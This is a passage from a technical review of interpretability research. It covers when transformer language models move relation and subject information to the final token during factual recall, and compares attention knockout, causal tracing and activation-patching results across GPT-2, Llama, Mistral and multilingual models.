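If both drops are described as falling in layers 10 to 20, the relation could still have moved strictly before the subject, or the two could have moved side by side, because the six-layer window blurs the curves. For example, if the relation moved in layers 12 to 14 and the subject in layers 15 to 17, the relation curve would be low at about layers 10 to 17 and the subject curve at about 13 to 20. Together, the two drops would cover about layers 10 to 20.

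*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) also finds that subject information reaches the last position in the middle layers, in this case in LLaMA-3-8B. It measures the size of the vector that attention carries from the subject tokens to the last position, which is large in those layers for correctly recalled facts. Because the method doesn't block attention, it doesn't shift attention to other tokens, but a large vector does not necessarily have a large effect on the answer. The measurement also covers only the subject.

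### Llama-3.2-3B: reading the last position

Lu and colleagues also projected the last position's residual stream onto the vocabulary. With their prompts, this can reveal the relation as well as the attribute, because "religion" and "currency" are tokens. If "religion" ranks first at the last position of "The official religion in Thailand is", information from that word has very probably reached that position.

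They counted close equivalents as well as the marked words. They reduced each top-ranked token to its dictionary form and discarded those with no similarity to the relation word in WordNet, a database of word meanings. They then asked GPT-4o to rate the rest from 0 to 1 and counted tokens that scored above 0.8. For example, "hue" would count as a match for "color", but "red" would not.

At layer 16, a relation word ranked first in 43.3 percent of the English prompts. The correct answer began to take over first place more often at layer 15, and did so most often at layer 21. In the Thailand example, "religion" would typically rank first in the middle layers, then "Buddhism" would take over in later layers.

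In a second measurement, Lu and colleagues examined the updates instead of the running total. They counted only the first extraction event for each prompt, which excludes later repetitions of the same answer. Attention layer 15 was especially important for the English prompts.

Attention often supplies the answer at layer 15, but the answer most often takes over the running total at layer 21, perhaps partly because an update has to outweigh everything the earlier layers have added. The same delay could affect the relation word, which may have reached the last position well before it ranked first. Comparing layer 16 for the relation with layer 15 for the attention updates therefore doesn't show that the answer arrives first, because the two measurements are of different kinds. When both are measured in the running total, the relation is prominent around layer 16 and the answer peaks at layer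 21.

This fits peak order, although a word's rank doesn't measure the effect of blocking attention to it. It fits strict order less well. If strict order held in the averages, relation words should rank first less often before the answer begins to rank first more often. But the answer is already starting to rank first at layer 15, while relation words still rank first for many prompts at layer 16. The knockout also shows no sign of a gap between the end of the relation's transfer and the start of the subject's.

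However, this overlap cannot rule out a strict order within individual prompts. Only one token can rank first at a given position and layer, so a prompt with "religion" at the top in layer 16 cannot also have "Buddhism" there. The two rates at that layer therefore come from different prompts. Each prompt might go through the same sequence, some a few layers sooner than others.

For the same reason, a succession of top-ranked words within one prompt is weak evidence for separate stages. After "Buddhism" overtakes "religion", the model may still be adding relation information that the top-ranked word doesn't reflect. The ranks also don't show what happened in the 56.7 percent of prompts where no relation word ranked first in layer 16. The model may represent the relation in a form that does not correspond to a single word, or the answer may already have replaced the relation word at the top.

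Separate knockout curves for each prompt, narrower windows, and a measure in which relation and answer do not compete for one place would help settle the matter. Even then, we would not know whether extraction uses the relation information. Lu and colleagues found by activation patching that different attention heads are most important for different relations, such as a book's original language and an animal's classification. We would expect this if the relation selects the heads, but also if every head copied its own kind of attribute regardless of the question, since only the heads that copy languages can help when the answer is a language.

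### Why the Llama result differs from GPT-2

The relation effect falls in the middle layers of Llama-3.2-3B, whereas in GPT-2 it is strongest in the early layers. The model family may not explain this difference, because the prompts and the definition of the relation also changed.

| Study | Model | Layers | Window | Axis marks | Tokens blocked as the relation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
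| Geva and colleagues | GPT-2 XL | 48 | 9 | centre | all outside the subject, except the last | relation lower, subject middle and upper |
| Geva and colleagues | GPT-J | 28 | 5 | centre | all outside the subject, except the last | relation lower but spread over layers 5–20; subject middle and upper |
| Endy and colleagues | GPT-2 355M, 774M, 1.5B | 24, 36, 48 | 9 | first layer | relation tokens; last token also tested separately | relation early and fading; subject late-intermediate |
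| Endy and colleagues | Llama 3 (three variants), Mistral (two) | varies | 9 | first layer | relation tokens; last token also tested separately | subject late-intermediate; early relation effect not listed |
| Lu and colleagues | Llama-3.2-3B | 28 | 6 | centre | hand-marked words, never the last | both in layers 10–20 |

The choice of definition could account for part of the difference, since only the broad definition would detect an early transfer through "is", "by" and other small words.

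The prompts could also matter. In eight of Lu and colleagues' ten English templates, at least one marked word comes before the subject, as in "The birth country of Ludwig van Beethoven is". The tokens of the name can then attend to "birth" and "country" and pick up relation information. When the last position later attends to the name, it may receive both subject and relation information, and all of it would count as subject information in the knockout results.

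The Llama 3 experiments of Endy and colleagues come closest to separating these explanations because they apply the GPT-2 procedure to the newer models, but the list of shared features leaves out the relation. If the relation's curve peaks early in those models, the later effect in Llama-3.2-3B would probably be due to the prompts or the marked words. A peak in the middle layers would instead suggest that the model family is responsible.

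### Qwen, DeepSeek and the readiness of the subject

One explanation for the order in GPT-2 XL is that the relation words are ready almost at once, whereas the subject needs many layers of MLP updates. In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) tested whether the subject's facts build up in the same way in other models, using 17 models of up to 14 billion parameters from the GPT, Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families.

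Their knockout differs from the one used to study the order. It sets the attention or MLP updates at the subject's last token to zero in five consecutive layers, starting with the layer shown on the plot's axis, and leaves attention at the last position unchanged. They check how many of the top 50 tokens are related to the subject, using a similarity score so that near-synonyms count. The experiment shows when information about the subject forms, but not when that information or the relation moves to the last position.

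In most GPT and Llama models, blocking early MLP layers caused a substantial loss, as in the original work. In most Qwen models, blocking early attention layers did so too. The DeepSeek models tested are distilled versions of Qwen and Llama (smaller models trained on a larger one's outputs). Their results generally matched those of the models they were based on, although the 7-billion-parameter version gave inconsistent results.

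The critical updates occur in early layers in all four families, which is the similarity that matters for timing. A change from MLPs to attention does not by itself mean that the subject is ready sooner or later, but it could affect what the subject's vector contains. If the prompt begins with the relation, early attention at the subject might collect the relation along with the rest of the subject's name.

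The main alternative explanation for Qwen is that its early attention only combines the tokens of multi-token names. Choe and colleagues tested this on 100 prompts with single-token subjects, and the difference between the model families remained. They did not test whether the attention brings in information from relation words.

Llama-3.2-3B is an exception within its family in these experiments. Blocking early attention at the subject caused a clear loss, unlike in Llama-3.1-8B. But Choe and colleagues found no clear contribution from attention at that position when they used causal tracing on the 3B model. Because the two methods gave different results, the evidence that the 3B model handles relation words differently is only tentative. Still, the overlap in this one model may not be typical of Llama.

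In all the models tested, restoring the state of the token right after the subject had a larger effect when the subject was a single token than when it was longer. Some of the subject's information may therefore move to the next token before it reaches the last position. A knockout of the direct connection from the subject would not capture the second step, from that token to the last position.

### Work from 2026 and larger models

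The account of subject enrichment and relation propagation is now standard, and *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (2026), which uses Llama-3.1-8B, presents it as canonical, with later refinements. However, recent attention experiments on the newer families have mostly addressed other questions, and they do not use the original method to retest whether relation information reaches the final token before the attribute is extracted.

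*How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) is the closest in design and covers Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as well as Qwen and Gemma models. Its experiments replace what attention carries from the negation words in a prompt, rather than blocking attention, in windows of four layers, each labelled by its first layer. The results favour an indirect route, in which negation affects other tokens of the prompt before it affects the prediction, over a mainly direct one.

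A word such as "not" changes which completion is correct, as a relation word does, although negation is not itself a relation. If relation words act through intermediate tokens as much as negation does, blocking only their direct connection to the last position would leave much of their influence in place. The direct connection could then matter most at a different layer from the one where most of the relation information arrives.

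*Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (2026) also raises doubts about the windows themselves. It looks for the smallest set of layers that the subject's representation must pass through for LLaMA 3.1 8B or Qwen3 8B to recall a fact. These sets are often sparse, with gaps between the layers, and one fact can have several sets that work equally well.

This concerns how the model processes the subject, not how it transfers subject information to the last position. But if transfer is similarly redundant, blocking a window of consecutive layers may close one route and leave another open in later layers. The resulting curve would show where the model has no alternative route, which need not be where most of the information normally moves. Endy and colleagues list the restriction to consecutive layers as a limitation of their method for much the same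 reason.

*Relation Before Entity* (Agarwal, 2026) tests the order in newer models, including Llama-3.2-3B and Llama-3-8B, and finds that the relation takes effect first. Its method, patching at the last position, measures when information there begins to control the answer, not when attention delivers it.

All these models are small by current standards; the largest Llama 3 model has 405 billion parameters. The largest models here, in Choe and colleagues' study, have 14 billion, but the experiments on them cover only the subject's last token. Among the transformers in the table with a stated result for both the relation and the subject, GPT-J is the largest, with 6 billion parameters. Knockouts on the multilingual EuroLLM and XGLM models do add further model families.

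## Patching hidden states at the last position

Attention knockout identifies the layers in which the last position needs to attend to other tokens, but it does not directly show what that position's vector contains after a given layer. Activation patching tests this by copying the vector from one run of the model into another and checking whether the answer then reflects the first run's relation, its subject, or both. If patching transfers the relation from layer 5 upwards but the subject only from layer 16, relation information took effect at the last position first.

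### Corruption and restoration

The best-known version is the causal tracing of Meng and colleagues. For "Beats Music is owned by", the steps are:

1. Run the prompt normally and save the hidden state (the vector) at every position and layer. The model predicts "Apple".
2. Add random noise to the embeddings of "Beats" and "Music" and run the model again. It can no longer recognize the subject, and the probability of "Apple" falls.
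3. Repeat the noisy run, but overwrite one hidden state with its saved value and let the later layers continue from there.

The mediating effect (ME) of the restored state is the probability that it brings back:

ME = P_restored(answer) − P_corrupted(answer)

Restoring the last position's hidden state after the top layer always recovers the original prediction, because the prediction depends only on that state. Finding the lowest layer at which restoring the state works is more informative.

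Over 1,000 prompts, the noise lowered GPT-2 XL's average probability for the answer from 27 to 8.5 percent. Meng and colleagues then restored what attention writes to the last position, ten layers at a time. The average recovered most, to 16.5 percent, around layer 32, two thirds of the way up. This agrees with the late subject effect in the knockout curves. It cannot show when relation information reaches the last position, because the relation words stayed intact in all three runs.

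Tracing shows where information is and knockout shows when it moves, so their curves have different shapes. If a model moves the relation to the last position only in layer 6, the knockout curve dips around layer 6 and then recovers. Restoring the last position has no effect up to layer 5 but works at every layer from 6 to the top, because each layer adds to the vector instead of replacing it. A large restoration effect in the upper layers therefore does not mean that information is still arriving there, since only the start of the effect shows when it arrived.

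Patching also detects relation information that a knockout of the relation words can miss because it reaches the last position through intermediate tokens. Since patching does not block attention, it does not shift attention weight to other tokens.

### Three stages in Mistral-7B-Instruct

Wang, Whyte and Xu (2024), in *Locating and Extracting Relational Concepts in Large Language Models*, applied this procedure to both parts of the prompt. They used about 3,500 subject-object pairs from 22 relations and put them into one template, as in "Given banana, the color of this food is". In one set of runs they added noise to the subject, and in another to the relation words. With an asterisk for the noisy part, the two effects are:

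ME(s) = P_restored(o | s*, r) − P(o | s*, r)

ME(r) = P_restored(o | s, r*) − P(o | s, r*)

Here o is the correct answer. The last token, "is", lies outside the relation slot and is the same in every prompt, so the last position starts with no information about the subject or the relation.

Their main model was Mistral-7B-Instruct, and they repeated this analysis on Llama-2-7B-chat. Both have 32 layers, which the study numbers from 0 to 31. Averaged over the relations, the effects at the last position fell into three stages:

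| Effect of restoring the last position | Mistral-7B-Instruct | Llama-2-7B-chat |
|---|---|---|
| none | layers 0–3 | layers 0–8 |
| relation only | layers 4–15 | layers 9–15 |
| relation and subject | layers 16–31 | layers 16–31 |

In both models, the relation takes effect before the subject. The table does not support strict order, because it shows only when the relation's transfer starts, not when it ends. The bottom row is not evidence against strict order, since relation information that arrived at layer 5 would still produce an effect at layer 31.

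The Llama result also helps explain the knockouts on Llama-3.2-3B, where Lu and colleagues found that relation and subject both matter in layers 10 to 20 of 28. In Llama-2-7B-chat, the relation's effect starts a little over a quarter of the way up and the subject's starts halfway up. They are seven layers apart, compared with twelve in Mistral. So in Llama models the relation could take effect before the subject, but later than it does in GPT-2.

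The prompts are unevenly spread across relations. Of the 3,359 that Wang and colleagues list for Mistral after filtering, 1,439 ask for a person's language or a landmark's country. If the average is over prompts, these two relations make up 43 percent of it, and a model can often guess both answers from the sound of a name. This matters more for the subject's onset than for the relation's, because guessing from a name may need less enrichment than recalling a fact about the subject.

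For grammatical tasks, such as giving the past tense of a verb or the comparative of an adjective, Wang and colleagues found the opposite order. The subject's effect was obvious from the first layer, while the relation's effect rose gradually. They suggest that grammatical rules do not need many layers of processing to capture a word's meaning. This fits the idea that the usual order reflects when each piece of information is ready. "Walked" is mostly "walk", so the subject's own token already favours the answer. The exception also shows that the method can detect subject information that arrives first.

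### Swapping the state between two prompts

Wang and colleagues then moved states between two intact prompts, which avoids noise altogether. Take these two:

- donor: "Given Japan, the capital of this country is" (Tokyo)
- recipient: "Given Brazil, the currency of this country is" (real)

The model first processes the donor, and the researchers save the vectors at its last position. They then run the recipient and replace its last-position vectors with the donor's in all layers up to a chosen end layer. Above that layer, the last position continues from the donor's vector but attends to the recipient's tokens. There are four possible answers:

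| Answer | Relation that prevails | Subject that prevails |
|---|---|---|
| real | recipient's (currency) | recipient's (Brazil) |
| Brasília | donor's (capital) | recipient's (Brazil) |
| Tokyo | donor's (capital) | donor's (Japan) |
| yen | recipient's (currency) | donor's (Japan) |

As the end layer moves up, the answer must eventually change from "real" to "Tokyo". If the relation becomes decisive at the last position in an earlier layer than the subject does, the answer changes to "Brasília" first. If the subject becomes decisive earlier, the answer changes to "yen" first.

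Wang and colleagues ran the experiment on ten relations and counted how often the model gave "Brasília"-type and "Tokyo"-type answers. They don't report separate results for Llama here. The ranges below cover the ten relations, and layers are now numbered from 1 to 32.

| End layer | Donor's relation, recipient's subject | Donor's own answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | 0% | 0% |
| 5–8 | 2–8% | 0% |
| 9–17 | 82–91% | 3–9% |
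| 18–32 | 2–6% | 87–98% |

The answer therefore follows the donor's relation from about layer 9 and the donor's subject from about layer 18. This is better evidence of order than two averaged knockout curves, which could show an order only because they average prompts that behave differently. A "Brasília" answer comes from a single pair of prompts, and it shows that, in that pair, the donor's relation already determined the answer at a layer where the donor's subject did not.

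For the relation between countries and currencies, the two rates in the bottom row add up to 101.6 percent, which would be impossible if each trial counted once and the two answers always differed. The researchers used different subjects for the donor and recipient, but the two subjects may have the same answer. Two countries may share a currency, and cucumbers and watermelons, both in the food set, are both green. For such a pair, the same word counts toward both outcomes. This overlap is too small to affect the pattern.

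Replacing the hidden state at every layer up to the end layer has the same effect on the next token as replacing it at the end layer alone, so it doesn't blur the timing as a wide knockout window does. Each layer's only input from the last position is the latest vector there, and the causal mask stops earlier positions from attending to the last one. With an end layer of 12, nothing that happened at the last position in layers 1 to 11 can affect the prediction once the donor's vector is in place after layer 12. The extra replacements matter only if the model generates further tokens, which can attend to the replaced states.

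### Could weak subject information already be there?

Wang and colleagues conclude that the states in the middle stage encode the relation without any subject information. The transplants alone do not justify this conclusion, because when the model answers "Brasília", the donor's vector may still contain some information about Japan that affects the answer less than what the later layers extract from "Brazil".

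A simple additive model shows how much the experiment could miss. Suppose attention adds one unit of subject information to the last position in each of layers 9 to 24, 16 in total, and the subject with more units determines the output. The donor's relation is already in place.

| End layer | Units for Japan | Units for Brazil | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | 16 | Brasília |
| 12 | 4 | 12 | Brasília |
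| 15 | 7 | 9 | Brasília |
| 17 | 9 | 7 | Tokyo |
| 24 | 16 | 0 | Tokyo |

The answer changes abruptly near layer 16, but the subject's transfer began at layer 9 and lasted until layer 24. Under these assumptions, a transplant shows when a transfer reaches its midpoint, not when it begins.

The same applies to the relation. The recipient's word "currency" remains available to the later layers, so "capital" prevails once more than half of its information is in place, and the rest may arrive much later. The transplants show that the relation's midpoint comes about nine layers before the subject's. This is close to peak order, but the two transfers could still overlap for many layers, so the transplants don't settle whether strict order holds.

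The results for the relation suggest that such overriding happens. In Mistral, restoring the last position after adding noise to the relation words has an effect from layer 4 (layer 5 in the transplant's numbering). Yet transplants that end in layers 5 to 8 produce the donor's relation in only 2 to 8 percent of cases. The donor's vector probably contains some relation information, enough to help when the relation words are noisy but not enough to override a different relation whose words are intact.

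Noise is a weaker rival than a real subject, so the mediation analysis gives faint subject information a better chance to show. It found no subject effect in layers 4 to 15, which is the best evidence in the study that little subject information has arrived by then. Even so, a small effect is easy to miss because Wang and colleagues measured it as a change in probability. For a hypothetical prompt, let the noise reduce the answer's probability to 1 percent, and let full subject information raise its log-odds by 6:

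| Share of subject information restored | Probability of the answer |
|---|---|
| none | 1% |
| a quarter | 4% |
| half | 17% |
| three quarters | 48% |
| all | 80% |

When half of the subject information has arrived, the measured effect is only about a fifth of its final size, and when only a quarter has arrived, the effect is barely visible on a plot. The scale therefore makes both onsets look later than they are, but it does not create their order, because the relation curve has the same lag.

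Subject information can also be present without being sufficient by itself. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) distinguish restoring a clean state in a corrupted run, which tests whether that state is sufficient, from putting a corrupted state into a clean run, which tests whether the original state was necessary. If an output requires both A and B, restoring A alone does nothing while B remains corrupted, even though A is necessary. Similarly, an early, rough trace of the subject at the last position might help a later head find the right facts at the subject's last token, but if that token is noisy, the head has no facts to find there.

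The transplants partly rule this out. They replace whatever the last position had collected about Brazil with whatever it had collected about Japan, and the model still names Brazil's capital. The answer therefore doesn't require an early trace of Brazil at the last position. Such a trace could still exist, since later attention to "Brazil" may resupply the information the transplant removed.

Patching traces only the difference between the two prompts, as Heimersheim and Nanda point out, so it cannot reveal information that the two subjects share. For example, Japan and Brazil are both countries, so the fact that the subject is a country could reach the last position in layer 5, and patching between the two prompts would not show it.

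The donor's own answer appears in 3 to 9 percent of cases with end layers 9 to 17, which does not necessarily mean that subject information is present early. Layer 17 here is layer 16 in the earlier numbering, the first layer where restoration showed a subject effect. If the figure is a plain average over the nine end layers, success in half of the cases at layer 17 and in none at the other eight would give 5.6 percent.

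Wang and colleagues also projected some last-position states onto the vocabulary, with mixed results. After "Given Roberto Clemente, the sport that this athlete plays is", the top tokens at layer 16 include football, basketball, tennis and cricket, but not baseball, which ranks first at layer 27. The layer 16 state therefore seems to reflect the category of sports but not yet the athlete. For the banana prompt, however, "yellow" already ranks first at layer 16, ahead of "color" and "purple". The subject may have contributed to that ranking, or yellow may be the model's default colour.

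Agarwal tested the subject separately with pairs of prompts that had the same relation but different subjects. Patching the last position transferred the donor prompt's subject in about 2.4 percent of cases in early and middle layers and in 88 to 97 percent in late layers. Patching the subject position transferred it in 90 to 100 percent of cases in early and middle layers and in only 2 to 4 percent in late layers. Agarwal takes this to rule out that subject information is absent until late in the network.

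That conclusion is correct but is weak evidence about enrichment. Success in the lowest layers is guaranteed, because replacing the embedding of the only word that differs must transfer the subject, as *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) notes for a similar experiment on family relationships. This success shows that the subject's identity is present, but not that its facts are ready for extraction. The late collapse is more informative, because once replacing the subject has no effect, the last position must already have what it needs from the subject's position. But the rates are based only on which answer the model gives, so a gradual transfer could still look sudden.

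Showing strict order would require finding the layer where the relation's transfer to the last position ends and the layer where the subject's begins. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* gives a criterion for the end: if patching the last position at some layer recovers the donor's prediction, later layers add no conflicting information from the other positions. The relation's transfer would therefore end at the lowest layer where patching between prompts that differ only in the relation gives complete recovery, and the subject's would begin at the lowest layer where patching between prompts that differ only in the subject changes the output at all. Both measurements need the difference between the two answers' scores, because a count of correct answers cannot distinguish complete recovery from a case where the donor's answer scores only slightly higher.

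### Noise and the wording of the prompt

The choice of corruption can change a result considerably. Zhang and Nanda tested GPT-2 XL on 145 pairs of factual prompts, corrupting the subject either by adding noise or by replacing it with another real subject, such as the Eiffel Tower with the Colosseum. They then restored MLP outputs at the subject's last token. The peak effect was two to five times as high with noise as with replacement, which produced hardly any peak.

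They suspect that noise creates inputs unlike the model's training data and so disrupts the mechanisms researchers want to observe. In a different task, GPT-2 small had to identify which of two people received an object. Restoring one group of attention heads recovered all of the normal score difference after a name was replaced, but only about half of it after noise was added.

In Wang and colleagues' template, noise also affects the subject and the relation unequally. The subject comes first, so the relation words can attend to it and noise on "banana" spreads to "color" and everything after it, but noise on "color" cannot spread back. When the subject is noisy, the layers above a restored state read damaged information from both the subject and relation positions, which makes recovery harder. This could move the subject's onset to a higher layer and widen its gap from the relation's onset.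 The transplants avoid this problem because both prompts are ordinary text, and they give the same order of onsets.

The amount of noise also matters. Meng and colleagues set it to three times the standard deviation of the token embeddings. With much less noise, the probability of the correct answer barely drops, which leaves little to restore. A mediating effect normally can't exceed the probability lost to the noise, and that loss may differ between the subject and the relation. Dividing each curve by its own loss would make the onsets easier to compare.

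Another limitation is the fixed position of the relation words. In "Given Japan, the capital of this country is", the relation word "capital" is four tokens before the last token, and the subject "Japan" is seven before it. Heads that mostly attend to nearby tokens could carry the relation to "is" within a few layers, either directly or through "of", "this" and "country". They would have to carry the subject farther. Some of the relation's lead may therefore come from its position. Wang and colleagues found a smaller lead in two templates that put the subject after the relation.

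*Functional Abstraction of Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (2025) uses templates in both orders and reports a similar boundary for the answer. It locates the answer's activations at the last position in layers 15 to 31, and the subject's and relation's activations at their own tokens in earlier layers. This supports late extraction but doesn't show when relation information reaches the last position.

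### From GPT-2 small to Llama 2 70B

Variengien and Winsor (2023), in *Look Before You Leap*, tested the same kind of swap on a much wider range of models, 18 in all, from the GPT-2, Pythia, Falcon and Llama 2 families, with 125 million to 70 billion parameters. They replaced the last position's vector in one layer at a time. Most of their 15 tasks supply the answer in the prompt, for example in a short story followed by a question about its main character or city. The donor and recipient prompts have different stories and may have different questions.

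In Pythia-2.8b, which has 32 layers, patches below layer 13 left the recipient's answer unchanged. At layers 15 and 16, the model answered the donor's question from the recipient's story as accurately as it answers a normal prompt. It mostly gave the donor's own answer only after layer 27. The question takes effect about halfway through the model, much later than a relation does in Mistral. Variengien and Winsor suggest that the model first works out the question's meaning at the question's tokens, and that attention then carries the result to the last position. Working out a whole question would take longer than working out a word such as "owned".

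The intermediate result, an answer to the donor's question based on the recipient's story, appeared with at least 70 percent of the normal probability in 98 of 106 combinations of model and task. It mostly failed to appear in large models on a simple pattern-copying task. The researchers suspect that these models handle both steps in the same layers, so no layer contains the request without the answer. This failure indicates what the test would show if relation and subject information arrived together.

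Two of the tasks test factual recall, using 94 countries and 243 well-known people. CounterFact was unsuitable because every relation had to apply to every subject, and a person, for example, has no capital city. When a question such as "On which continent did Muhammad Ali live?" is followed by "Answer:", the last token is the colon, which does not itself indicate the relation. Variengien and Winsor treat the relation as the request and the subject as the context. After patching, the model again answered the donor's relation for the recipient's subject. They consider this consistent with Geva and colleagues' account, in which the two steps occur in separate layers.

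In Llama 2 70B, the largest model, the combination was strongest on factual recall at layer 42 of 80. The effect was confined to a narrow range around that layer, and the donor's state took over completely soon after the layer where it began to matter. The relation becomes decisive before the subject, but seemingly by only a few layers. In Mistral-7B-Instruct, the gap is about nine layers out of 32. Size alone does not explain the difference, since Falcon 40B has a wider spread, and Variengien and Winsor leave open whether the cause is scale or architecture.

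In Llama, patching supports the relation-first order at both 7 and 70 billion parameters, but in the larger model both kinds of information become decisive near the middle of the network. A knockout window spanning a fifth of the layers would cover 16 layers of Llama 2 70B, too many to separate two transfers so close together. This could explain why the knockout on Llama-3.2-3B found a single shared range, although the two experiments differ in model, prompts and method. Researchers have run both knockout and patching on the same models in the multilingual EuroLLM and XGLM families, which removes at least the difference in model.

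## Knockout and patching compared in the same multilingual models

Fierro, Foroutan and colleagues (2025) applied both knockout and patching to the same three multilingual models in *How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?* In their knockouts, the last position relies on non-subject positions throughout the network, both before and after its reliance on the subject peaks. Patching shows a clearer sequence in two of the models, where the relation takes effect first, then the answer's language, and then the answer itself.

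### Models and prompts

XGLM (7.5 billion parameters, 32 layers) and EuroLLM (9 billion, 42 layers) are decoder-only transformers like GPT-2 and Llama, but their training data cover 30 and 35 languages. The third model, mT5-xl (3.7 billion parameters), has a separate encoder and decoder with 24 layers each. The encoder takes a prompt with a blank where the answer belongs, and each prompt token can attend to all the others, including later ones. The decoder then generates the missing text, using cross-attention to get information from the prompt. In cross-attention, the queries come from the decoder, and the keys and copied content come from the encoder's final output.

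In mT5, the last position is a token in the decoder, either the marker for the blank or a filler word before the answer, such as an article. The relation words are in the encoder's input, so the last position starts with almost no information about the relation.

The facts come from mParaRel, which contains machine-translated ParaRel templates in 45 languages. Fierro and colleagues used English and ten other languages. For each fact, they tried every available paraphrase and chose one at random from those the model completed correctly. XGLM completed 43.7 percent of the English facts but only 5.1 percent of the Ukrainian ones, so the sample of facts differs between languages. They left out Japanese, Hebrew and Persian for both decoder-only models, and Korean for XGLM, because the models gave too few correct answers.

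### The non-subject curves

Each knockout covered a window of about 18 percent of the layers, as in the original experiments on GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. The windows were six layers for XGLM, seven for EuroLLM and four for mT5, and were labelled by their central layer. The researchers separately blocked attention to the subject, the non-subject positions and the last position. In mT5, they blocked the decoder's cross-attention. Blocking the last position's attention to itself had a negligible effect in the two decoder-only models, so whether the non-subject group includes that position matters little in those models.

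In all three models, the subject's effect was greatest in the later layers, as in GPT-2 XL. The non-subject positions had an effect throughout the network. In XGLM, blocking them caused the largest drop in the early layers and smaller drops through to the end. In EuroLLM and mT5, their effect peaked once in the early layers and again in the later ones. The curves were fairly similar across languages.

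If the non-subject positions stand in for the relation, the XGLM results support peak order but not strict order, at least on average. EuroLLM is harder to classify because one of its two non-subject peaks comes early and the other falls in the same part of the network as the subject peak. Fierro and colleagues conclude that the non-subject flow does not strictly precede the subject flow, and that knockout alone cannot show which path the relation information takes.

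### Swapping relations, subjects and languages

The patching experiments copy the last position's state from a donor prompt into a recipient prompt, one layer at a time. In one set of pairs, the two prompts share a language but differ in relation and subject. In two other sets, the donor is in English and the recipient is in another language, so the output language can be tracked separately.

| Donor | Recipient | Output | What the donor's state determines |
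|---|---|---|---|
| The capital of France is | The language spoken in Germany is | German | neither relation nor subject |
| | | Berlin | relation only |
| | | French | subject only |
| | | Paris | the whole answer |
| France's capital is | La capital de Alemania es | Berlin (English spelling) | output language, but not the subject |
| | | París | subject, but not the output language |
| France's capital is | El idioma oficial de Francia es | París | relation, but not the output language |
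| | | French | output language, but not the relation |

The Spanish spelling "Berlín" would mean that the output language still came from the recipient, so Fierro and colleagues counted an output only if the words in the two languages had different spellings.

The same-language comparison used a sample of 1,000 examples. In the decoder-only models, the donor's relation determined the answer first, producing answers such as "Berlin". In higher layers, the answer became "Paris", which means that the last position no longer needed the recipient's subject. In this example, "Germany" comes after "language spoken" and can attend to it, yet the model can still extract "Berlin" from the recipient, so attending to one relation does not restrict the subject's representation to that relation's answer.

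Patching starts to produce "Paris" at the layers where extraction events peak for English. Fierro and colleagues infer that the answer enters the last position's state at an extraction event. If the answer were already present in lower layers in a form that vocabulary projection could not read, patching those layers should also have produced "Paris". Patching is therefore a useful check on the projection method, although it can miss a weak early trace of the answer.

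The pairs that differ in both language and relation give the clearest evidence that the relation comes before the output language. The table below shows how often the donor's state determined only the relation or only the output language, for the six non-English languages that the study kept for every model.

| Recipient's language | XGLM: relation only / language only | EuroLLM: relation only / language only | mT5: relation only / language only |
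|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 18% / 4% | 42% / 3% | 1% / 8% |
| Vietnamese | 9% / 7% | 4% / 8% | 1% / 12% |
| Turkish | 36% / 6% | 57% / 5% | 3% / 9% |
| Russian | 65% / 4% | 62% / 9% | 6% / 9% |
| Ukrainian | 17% / 17% | 66% / 2% | 4% / 9% |
| Arabic | 40% / 2% | 53% / 1% | 2% / 8% |

In XGLM and EuroLLM, the relation became decisive without the language much more often than the language did without the relation. The exceptions are Ukrainian in XGLM and Vietnamese in EuroLLM, the only languages in the table that the respective model's training data did not cover. Both exceptions rest on few cases. Ukrainian had six of each kind, while Vietnamese had four in which only the relation became decisive and eight in which only the language did.

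Many pairs produced neither mixed output. In EuroLLM, for example, 42 percent of the Spanish pairs produced the "París" type of answer and 3 percent the "French" type. The remaining pairs may have switched directly from the recipient's answer to the donor's, or produced some other word. The sequence is well supported for pairs that produced a mixed output, but it may not hold for every prompt.

When the pairs shared a relation and differed only in language and subject, the output was often "Berlin" and rarely "París". In EuroLLM, "Berlin"-type answers appeared in 64 percent of the Russian pairs and 34 percent of the Spanish pairs, while "París"-type answers appeared in about 5 percent of each. The language therefore became decisive before the subject did. Fierro and colleagues place the transfer of the language just before the extraction phase.

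These pairs also showed that a model can use a relation from an English prompt to answer a prompt in another language. In the decoder-only models, inserting the English state in middle layers barely reduced the probability of the recipient's correct answer, and for some languages the probability rose. The models seem to represent the relation better in English than in those languages. Lu and colleagues found a related weakness in Llama-3.2-3B. At layer 16, a relation word ranked first about 11 percentage points less often for the other languages than for English.

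### How both results can be right

The knockouts and the swaps differ in what they test and in which information they affect. Blocking the non-subject positions removes everything the last position would have received from them. This includes the relation, anything that marks the prompt's language or the kind of word that should come next, and possibly subject information that those positions have collected. The late non-subject effect therefore need not come from the relation.

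The patching results show that attention delivers the output language in the later layers. When the donor is "France's capital is" and the model answers "París", the relation comes from the donor's state, but the Spanish spelling does not. The model must have obtained the output language from the recipient's tokens in layers above the patch. Some of this information could have come from non-subject words such as "El idioma oficial", which would contribute to a late peak in the non-subject curve. It could also have come from "Francia", a Spanish word, and a knockout would then count it as subject information. Blocking words such as "idioma" separately from the other non-subject words would help distinguish these possibilities.

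The knockout measure might add to the late peak. In their causal tracing, Fierro and colleagues found that changes in probability overstated the importance of some tokens relative to others, so they based their main conclusions on the answer's raw score. Their knockout curves still use the relative change in probability, and the answer's probability also falls if a late knockout only makes the model less certain that the next word should be a Spanish noun.

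Even if some of the late effect comes from relation words, the relation could also have arrived early. Suppose attention brings eight units of relation information to the last position in layers 5 to 10, and four more in layers 28 to 33. Blocking attention in either range reduces the probability of the answer, so the knockout curve has two dips. Patching in a donor's state after layer 12 brings eight units for "capital", and the recipient's words later add four for "language". The donor's relation determines the answer, so the patching result shows only the early transfer.

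In the same example, if the later layers supplied twelve units of relation information instead of four, the recipient's relation would be the stronger one and the model would answer "German". The frequent "Berlin" answers therefore suggest that, for those prompts, any relation information in the late peak is too weak to override what the last position already has. The model may still rely on it to make the correct answer more probable.

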